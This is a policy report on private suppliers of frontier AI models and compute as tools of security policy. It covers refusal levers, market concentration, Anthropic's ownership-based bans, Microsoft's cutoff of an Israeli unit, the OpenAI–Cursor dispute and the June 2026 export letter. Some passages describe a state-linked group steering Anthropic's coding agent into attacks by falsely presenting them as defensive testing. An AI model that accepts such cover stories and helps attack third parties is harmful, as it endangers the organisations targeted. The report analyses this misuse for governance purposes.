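# Private suppliers of frontier AI models and computing power as instruments of security policy

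## What providers supply and how they can withhold it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Training one, or serving it to customers on a large scale, takes a data centre with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few customers could afford such hardware, and the leading American developers do not hand over copies of their best models, so customers rent access. They send requests over the internet, through an interface called a model API, to a model that stays on the machines of its developer or of a cloud company. In this report, a provider is a private company that sells access to frontier models or to the computing power that trains and runs them. A compute provider is a provider that rents out the chips themselves.

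A company that supplies frontier AI models or computing power can stop supplying them. This has become a matter of security policy because the models can help attackers as well as defenders find weaknesses in software, and because a government can order or press a provider to choose between customers.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an AI assistant to look for security holes in the software that runs the pumps. The water company bought the assistant from a small software firm that never trained a model. The firm passes the question to one of Anthropic's models through an account with Amazon's cloud, and Amazon runs the model on its own chips. This arrangement is common. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, the big cloud companies all host models from outside developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

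The software firm knows the customer best because it has a contract with the water company and can read the question. It can also close the account within minutes.

Amazon can tell less about who is using the model. Its customer is the software firm, which sends the engineer's questions and those of all its other clients through a single account. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models once they are in use, that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who asks the questions are generally different parties. Checking identities is fairly easy for a training run, where a large customer commits to a long job. It is harder for API requests, which are small, numerous and often generated by programs, and which a user can spread over several false identities. Amazon can therefore immediately cut off the software firm and all its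 clients, but it would probably need the firm's help to cut off only the water company.

Anthropic decides what its model may do and trains it to refuse some requests. It has less control over the machines the model runs on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that when a cloud partner sells a developer's model, the developer may lack operational control of the computing power involved, and so could not, for instance, move it to research. Customers who buy through a cloud partner can still lose access if the developer disables the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export-control order, customers of the cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no remedy in their contracts.

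*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a compute provider, which supplies the chips that AI models run on, can learn about its customers' work. At a minimum, the provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the machines. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one (inference), and how much computing the job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider's control is similarly coarse, because shutting down a developer's machines cuts off everyone who was using them, including customers such as a water company.

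In this example, Amazon provides two of the layers. Other chains are longer. Microsoft, for instance, rents some chips from "neoclouds" (younger companies that specialise in AI hardware) and rents them on to its own customers. Each extra link adds a company that can end the service and that knows less about the end user.

### Rented, sold and downloaded

Providers have this control only while the product stays on their own machines. Once a buyer owns chips outright, the seller can only refuse further orders. Nvidia and AMD designed some chips, including the H20 and the MI308X, to comply with US export controls, and Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of these to companies based in China. Those already delivered will keep working even if the US government blocks future sales. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, where the owner can end the rental.

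The same contrast holds for models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it or find out what they do with it. The holder can also train it further. Ansari points out that this removes the controls built into the model, although controls on a platform that hosts it can remain.

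Hardware remains a constraint, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer, so most organisations that want to use it will presumably rent it from a company that hosts it. That company, rather than the developer, can then cut off their access.

### The levers

Refusal means declining, suspending or ending service, and a provider can aim it at a customer, a group of customers or a kind of use. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) recounts a case from banking in which a provider refused a customer. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, turned away La Poste, the French postal operator, on the ground that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to follow an open-access model.

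A provider can also accept a customer but forbid certain uses. It might let an engineer probe her own company's software but not anyone else's. This restriction is hard to enforce when the provider sees only the requests. In 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing.

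Suspending an account usually does more damage than refusing the customer at the start, because the customer by then relies on the service. The June 2026 withdrawal in effect suspended every account's access to the two models concerned.

Access tiers are levels of capability or safeguards available only to customers who meet stated conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Kimi K3 with leading American models. They tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, to measure the models' full capability.

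Differential pricing means charging groups of customers different prices for the same service, including through discounts and free credits. A cloud company already does this when it gives university laboratories free credits and bills a bank at the list price. Its motive is commercial, but a provider could use the same method to favour, for example, the people who defend hospitals and waterworks.

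### How concentrated the supply is

These levers have little force against a customer who can go elsewhere. A chokepoint is a position in a supply network from which one actor can cut others off because substitutes are few. Whether AI providers hold such positions depends a good deal on the layer of the supply network and on who is counting the substitutes.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The owners use some of this for their own products, and Meta had no cloud division to rent it out. For cloud services as a whole, TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites figures from the analysts Synergy Research Group. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and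 Google 16. AI services made up only about a third of that market, so these shares are a rough guide to AI capacity. Two new sellers, Anthropic and SpaceX, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off their customers, but their own suppliers can also cut them off, because the two companies own very little of the computing power they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, some of which sell rival models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing use in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million and Anthropic's at 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error.

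Estimates of which company leads the market for models differ. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI took about 56 per cent of their spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports the survey and notes that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, from an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic 32 per cent of enterprise usage in mid-2025, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent. Spending and usage are different measures, and the dates differ too, but given these investments, both rankings should probably be treated with caution.

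In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) measures market concentration at each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu puts usage of frontier models near 1,150, the equivalent of about nine equal firms, and cloud services at 1,410, or about seven. Further up the supply chain, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only one company makes them. On these figures, the main chokepoints are the chip industry's suppliers rather than the companies that rent out models.

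That conclusion is less certain for models than for chips. A 56 per cent share contributes 3,136 points on its own, and the Menlo shares contribute more than 2,000 in total, so either survey would put the enterprise market over the 1,800 line. Akimitsu also reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many models. Its largest provider has 19 per cent, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of its activity in July 2026. But people who buy through a marketplace are probably those who find switching easy. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues more generally that chokepoint power depends on the cost of switching and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as on market share. It adds that a second supplier helps little if both suppliers rely on the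 same cloud platform.

Two providers may also answer to the same government. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to figures used by Woodward and Rogoyski. A European ministry that switches from one American provider to another protects itself against the first company's decisions but gains little protection against those of the US government.

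### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence concerns how states control companies that operate in their territory. They argue that a few hubs tend to handle most of the traffic in economic networks, because firms seek economies of scale and users want to be where other users are. A state with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon, even though it was not built for that purpose.

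A state can use its control of a network hub against others in two ways. Through the chokepoint effect, it limits or penalises their use of the hub, which harms them because the hub is so hard to bypass. Through the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everybody else, it collects the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub comply. SWIFT met both conditions, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States, acting with its allies, could read SWIFT's traffic and have banks expelled. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could make American internet companies hand over data but had no institutions for ordering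 them to cut off other countries.

Rented AI models fit much of Farrell and Newman's account. The text of each request passes through the provider's systems, so a provider, or a government with the legal power to demand its records, could learn what a foreign customer is working on. A compute provider would learn far less. The US government also has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers and cloud companies, because they are American. The June 2026 order suggests that it has the domestic institutions for AI services that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet.

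Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI models worst in explaining why customers stay. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so it gains nothing by leaving on its own. An engineer gets the same answer from a model however many other people use it, and her company can switch without persuading others to do the same. Farrell and Newman exclude markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity that needs no network infrastructure. Access to models begins to resemble such a market when several models are about equally good, and a downloaded model has no hub at all. When one provider's model is clearly ahead, its foreign customers' position is closer to one country's dependence on another for a good it cannot replace, an older idea that Farrell and Newman distinguish from their own. Cloud capacity and chips fit the theory better because they take years to build.

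In Farrell and Newman's account, the state is the actor and uses companies as its instruments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That wording could include a private provider with its own aims.

### Who makes the decision

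A cut-off can begin in three ways, though all look alike to the customer who loses access. A provider may act on its own policy, as SWIFT did with La Poste, and the customer's dispute is then with the company. It may act under a government order, in which case the company may be as unhappy as the customer. Or it may refuse a government, either by declining to serve it or by keeping limits on use that officials want removed, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A dependent government, one whose work relies on a provider it does not control, is then left without a supplier.

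A single case can fall into more than one of these categories. The June 2026 order required licences for foreign users, but American users also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order, and the result will look to outsiders like the company's own policy.

There are four competing views on who should decide which customers get access. The first is that providers should choose their own customers, as other private sellers mostly do. The second is that the government should decide, because national security is its responsibility. The third is that the law should set out in advance what providers must check and whom they must serve, for example through know-your-customer (KYC) rules on verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The fourth is that governments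 should depend less on foreign providers, so that a refusal does them less harm, whoever decides on it.

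## The view that providers should choose their own customers

Most private firms may turn a customer away, and providers claim the same freedom. US law largely supports them. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted that a business may decide whom to deal with, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Providers also argue on security grounds that they see misuse of their models before anyone else does, can act on it within hours, and know best what their models can do and where the safeguards fail.

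Providers' claim that they see misuse first is most convincing when one attacker targets many victims. Suppose a hacker uses a single model against thirty companies. Each company can see only the traces on its own network, if it notices them at all, while the provider can find all thirty targets in the hacker's requests. The provider can then ban the accounts without a court order and adjust its filters to catch the next attempt. A ministry would first have to learn of the attack, probably from the provider.

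Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, describe choosing their customers as a responsibility as well as a right. Anthropic wrote in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that "Responsible AI companies can and should take decisive action" so that the technology serves American and allied interests. OpenAI stressed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it kept "full discretion over our safety stack", the protections it runs around its models, even under a military contract. Anthropic's limits on military use rest on a similar claim. Both companies also choose which customers get better access, through programmes for defenders such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

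Providers can also argue that someone has to decide which customers get access. In September 2025, US export rules did not generally stop an American developer from selling model access to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. If Anthropic had sold to every such subsidiary, that decision would also have had security consequences.

### Refusing by country and by owner

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that companies based in Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use Anthropic's commercial services. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted places, and in July 2024 it began blocking requests to its model API from those places. Such a rule depends on the customer's location, which a determined customer can disguise.

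On 4 September 2025, Anthropic added a rule barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not sell, wherever that organisation operates. This includes every company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places. A software firm in Singapore with a parent company in Shenzhen could previously have signed up as a Singaporean customer, but now it cannot, even if a Dutch holding company sits between the two. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

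The 50 per cent threshold is easy to apply, but the wording about control is broader. A Chinese investor with 40 per cent of a company's shares and the right to appoint its board might well count as controlling it, and Anthropic would decide.

Anthropic's main argument is that authoritarian governments in these countries can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. The rule therefore excludes customers whom nobody has accused of misuse, which puts, say, a Chinese-owned games studio in Canada at a real disadvantage. But a provider that waited for evidence against each subsidiary would probably get it only after the harm was done, if at all.

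An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would also cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Because country lists already existed, this can be true only of limits based on ownership. Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue before its rivals did is some evidence of sincerity. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly advocated technology sanctions on China.

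Anthropic also gives a competitive reason in its announcement. It warns that the excluded companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and then compete with trusted technology companies in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those trusted companies, so it has a commercial interest in the result, though its security argument may be entirely sound.

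### What triggers a ban, and what the public can see

Most refusals are much more routine. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, that it may warn, suspend or ban a user who breaks its usage policy, consumer or commercial terms, or supported regions policy. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

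By these figures, appeals numbered about 3.5 per cent of bans, and Anthropic upheld roughly one appeal in nine. Neither figure gives the error rate among people who never appealed. Some of them were presumably spammers who opened another account, and others may have been wrongly banned customers who gave up. Anthropic does not break down the 11.4 million bans by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many were related to security.

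The number of serious cyber cases is probably far smaller. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to develop attack tools, such as malware.

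Anthropic also publishes case studies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud, weapons development and distillation. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than forty networks. A network can contain any number of accounts, which makes the two companies' enforcement hard to compare.

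### GTG-1002 as a test of provider monitoring

The best-known case of a provider catching such a group is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September. The roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

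Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. It published a report on the attack on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

The case supports the claim that a provider can see what individual victims cannot, because Anthropic connected about thirty targets to one operation. It gives weaker support to the claim about speed. A provider can close a known account almost at once, but Anthropic took days to find all the accounts behind this campaign, and some intrusions had succeeded before it stopped the group. The company says that the operators' cover story kept them undetected long enough to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually exposed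 them. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

Ansari's survey of controls on models in use gives a reason to expect such delays. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial service. But he judged them ready only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A state-sponsored espionage group is presumably more capable than that.

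Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims, gave no evidence for its attribution to China and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and saw the novelty in the orchestration and volume of the work. Those analysts were assessing the importance of the case, so their views do not independently confirm what happened. A reader commenting under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) summarised one critic's complaint as a request for artefacts that would help defenders find the attack on their networks.

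A company can fairly reply to this complaint that victims may not want publicity, that an investigation may require secrecy, and that ordinary open-source tools leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. But if it asks others to trust its monitoring, it could show its full evidence to a body such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and let that body publish a verdict.

Anthropic disclosed more in its September 2026 report, which included a section on indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than twenty organisations. Anthropic said its attribution agreed with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard, and it cited a Microsoft report from two months earlier that described the same method of theft, so readers can compare the accounts. Anthropic's report also shows a gap in account-based monitoring. In another case, criminals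 who had stolen a company's API key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to the provider to come from a legitimate customer.

Even when a provider succeeds in banning a customer, it learns little about what that customer does next. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If the people behind GTG-1002 moved to another company's model in October 2025, Anthropic had no direct way of knowing.

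### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In the best-known case of a cloud company refusing a military customer, journalists, not the provider, found the misuse. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a review with help from an outside law firm.

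On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Smith explained that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The decision did not cover Microsoft's other work with the ministry, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

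Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit for one kind of use, without having to drop a whole ministry or country. A government would find it hard to write such a fine distinction into an export rule.

The case is evidence against the claim that providers see misuse first, at least for companies that supply storage and computing power. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's stored content and had based its review on business records such as financial statements and internal messages. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. A compute provider that respects its customers' privacy will often miss misuse until somebody else reports it. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted.

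### Mandate, appeal and consistency

When Anthropic refuses every company under Chinese control, or Microsoft decides which surveillance by a foreign army is acceptable, a few unelected executives are making choices that resemble foreign policy. Providers can reply that refusing to help is different from governing. Microsoft did not forbid Israel to store phone calls, and other companies remained free to sell it the storage. OpenAI says in its statement on the Pentagon contract that AI development needs deep collaboration with the democratic process.

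This reply holds only while the refused customer can go elsewhere. If one provider's model is clearly the best, or if all the leading providers adopt the same rule, their decisions have much the same effect as a law that no legislature passed. The reply also creates a problem for the providers, because a refusal does little for security when the customer can easily find another supplier.

A customer who thinks a decision was wrong usually has to appeal to the company that made it. Anthropic's figures show that appeals sometimes succeed, but Anthropic employs or appoints the reviewers. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on complaint handling for certain features of its chatbot, which gives the public some view of the process. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on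 switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops.

Providers have a good reason to ban suspected hackers first and review the ban later, because advance notice would give an attacker time to finish the attack. That reason does not apply to a company that loses access because of its shareholders, since a few weeks' notice and an outside review of its ownership would create little extra danger. Providers could offer more protection in such cases without slowing their response to attacks.

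Private rules are also uneven. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could still turn to other American developers that had no such rule. Rules can differ even for the same model. After OpenAI moved to block traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit after months of employee protests and a newspaper investigation. A military unit that attracts no such attention might keep its services.

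Defenders of private choice can argue that partial enforcement is better than none, and that different policies let companies learn from each other. This is reasonable for bans on individual attackers, but less persuasive for rules about whole countries, where a refused customer can buy an equivalent service from another provider and the refusal mainly hurts the company that made it.

### Mixed motives: OpenAI and Cursor

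Providers compete with many of the companies they supply, so a decision made for security reasons can also serve a commercial purpose. Their warnings about misuse may also help to sell their products. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the industry's announcements about dangerous models could be called "fear, uncertainty and doubt", an old marketing tactic, at a time when developers need enormous investment. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released its September 2026 threat report. The warnings may still be true, but these commercial interests are a reason to want outside confirmation.

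OpenAI's dispute over Cursor illustrates the problem. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies, and OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the contract. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and to withhold new models, including its forthcoming Astra, in the meantime.

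OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owned both companies. OpenAI also argued that Astra's greater capabilities made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used the model. The timing also has a possible innocent explanation, because the contract gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership.

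Commercial motives are just as easy to find. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted Cursor for a strong coding product against rivals including OpenAI's Codex, and that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The market research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost in May.

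Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI through their own API keys. This exception is a little odd if the danger lay in what SpaceX might do with the models' answers, since those answers would presumably still have appeared in SpaceX's software. But each developer would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which could then have banned that developer alone, so the exception is compatible with either motive.

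Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The developers who preferred OpenAI's models had the most to lose, though they had no part in the dispute.

The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections for the use of its models and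 their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible.

This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason and a commercial dispute equally well. If OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to comply, stricter terms and technical checks were a sensible remedy, and the threat to leave may have secured them. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that neither company disclosed the financial terms. TechCrunch, whose article Clubic summarises, guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity.

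The new protection for outputs could also serve both purposes. Rules on outputs can stop SpaceX from using them to train Grok, which would protect OpenAI's business even if it made nobody safer. OpenAI has not published the protections or explained what changed between August and December, so its customers cannot tell which concern the agreement settled. An independent auditor could check whether SpaceX keeps to the new terms without making their price public.

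## The view that the government should decide who gets access

Arms makers need a government licence before they sell abroad, and supporters of state control think a similar rule should apply to AI models that can break into other people's software. They argue that security is the government's duty because the harm falls on the public. If attackers use a model to shut down a city's water supply, the residents suffer whether or not they are the provider's customers, and they expect the government to respond.

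Officials may also know things that a provider does not. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign army's hackers have opened accounts through a front company, but be unable to warn the provider without exposing its source. The government is also better placed to judge how vulnerable its own networks are. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an administration official used this argument in June 2026, saying that one of Anthropic's models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

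Supporters can add that voters can remove a government that makes these decisions badly, but have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In an essay published two days before the government restricted the company's models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes the passage and notes that Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, concluded that the events of that month had established that the government, rather than companies, would determine whether a model was too dangerous.

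### The executive order of 2 June

Much of the pressure for government control came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing to find and repair such flaws. By May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block their release.

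On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order close to that position, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers can ask officials to assess a model, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

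Participation is voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Axios credits this clause to Trump's adviser David Sacks, who feared that the largest developers would capture a licensing system.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences for two models. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the administration had done exactly what the order said it would not do. That fairly describes the practical effect, but the two measures do not conflict in law. The clause limits only what its own section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws, including export control.

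### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's action concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Some reports confusingly call all of Anthropic's recent models "Mythos". Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model, according to TechCentral. Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards against misuse, and lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5. Anthropic said the action did not affect its other models, so Mythos Preview, the earlier model from April, presumably remained available.

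On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in a Bloomberg report reproduced by NewsTimes, 2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

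The government relented in stages, and on 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, about 100 organisations according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, because they could vet about 100 organisations but not the hundreds of millions of users Anthropic said Fable had.

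On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 was more limited. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations, and that Anthropic would coordinate with the government before giving it to more of its Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Officials thus kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

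### The legal basis for the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence because its product is on a control list. Under Part 744, it may also need one because of who the customer is or what the customer intends to do, even if the product is not listed.

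The control list was of little use against Anthropic. The Biden administration had added an entry for the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced models. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule containing that entry, and it did not enforce the rule in the meantime.

Lutnick therefore used Part 744, which lets BIS tell a company in an "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for named exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

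That breadth fits poorly with the provision Lutnick cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A Japanese hospital does not obviously fall under that section. Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section may suit a general restriction better.

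Foreigners inside the United States counted because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Seattle shows the source code of a controlled product to a Canadian engineer it employs on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and lawyers disagree about whether a model's answer counts as a release. Giving someone the weights almost certainly does, because the weights are the technology. But Rozenshtein points out that customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might have needed some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

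The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use is not a release. A user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

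Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory with enough access to a model can copy much of its ability through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay replies that if the regulations do not treat object code as a release, despite the risk of reverse engineering, it is hard to see why they should treat access to a model as one.

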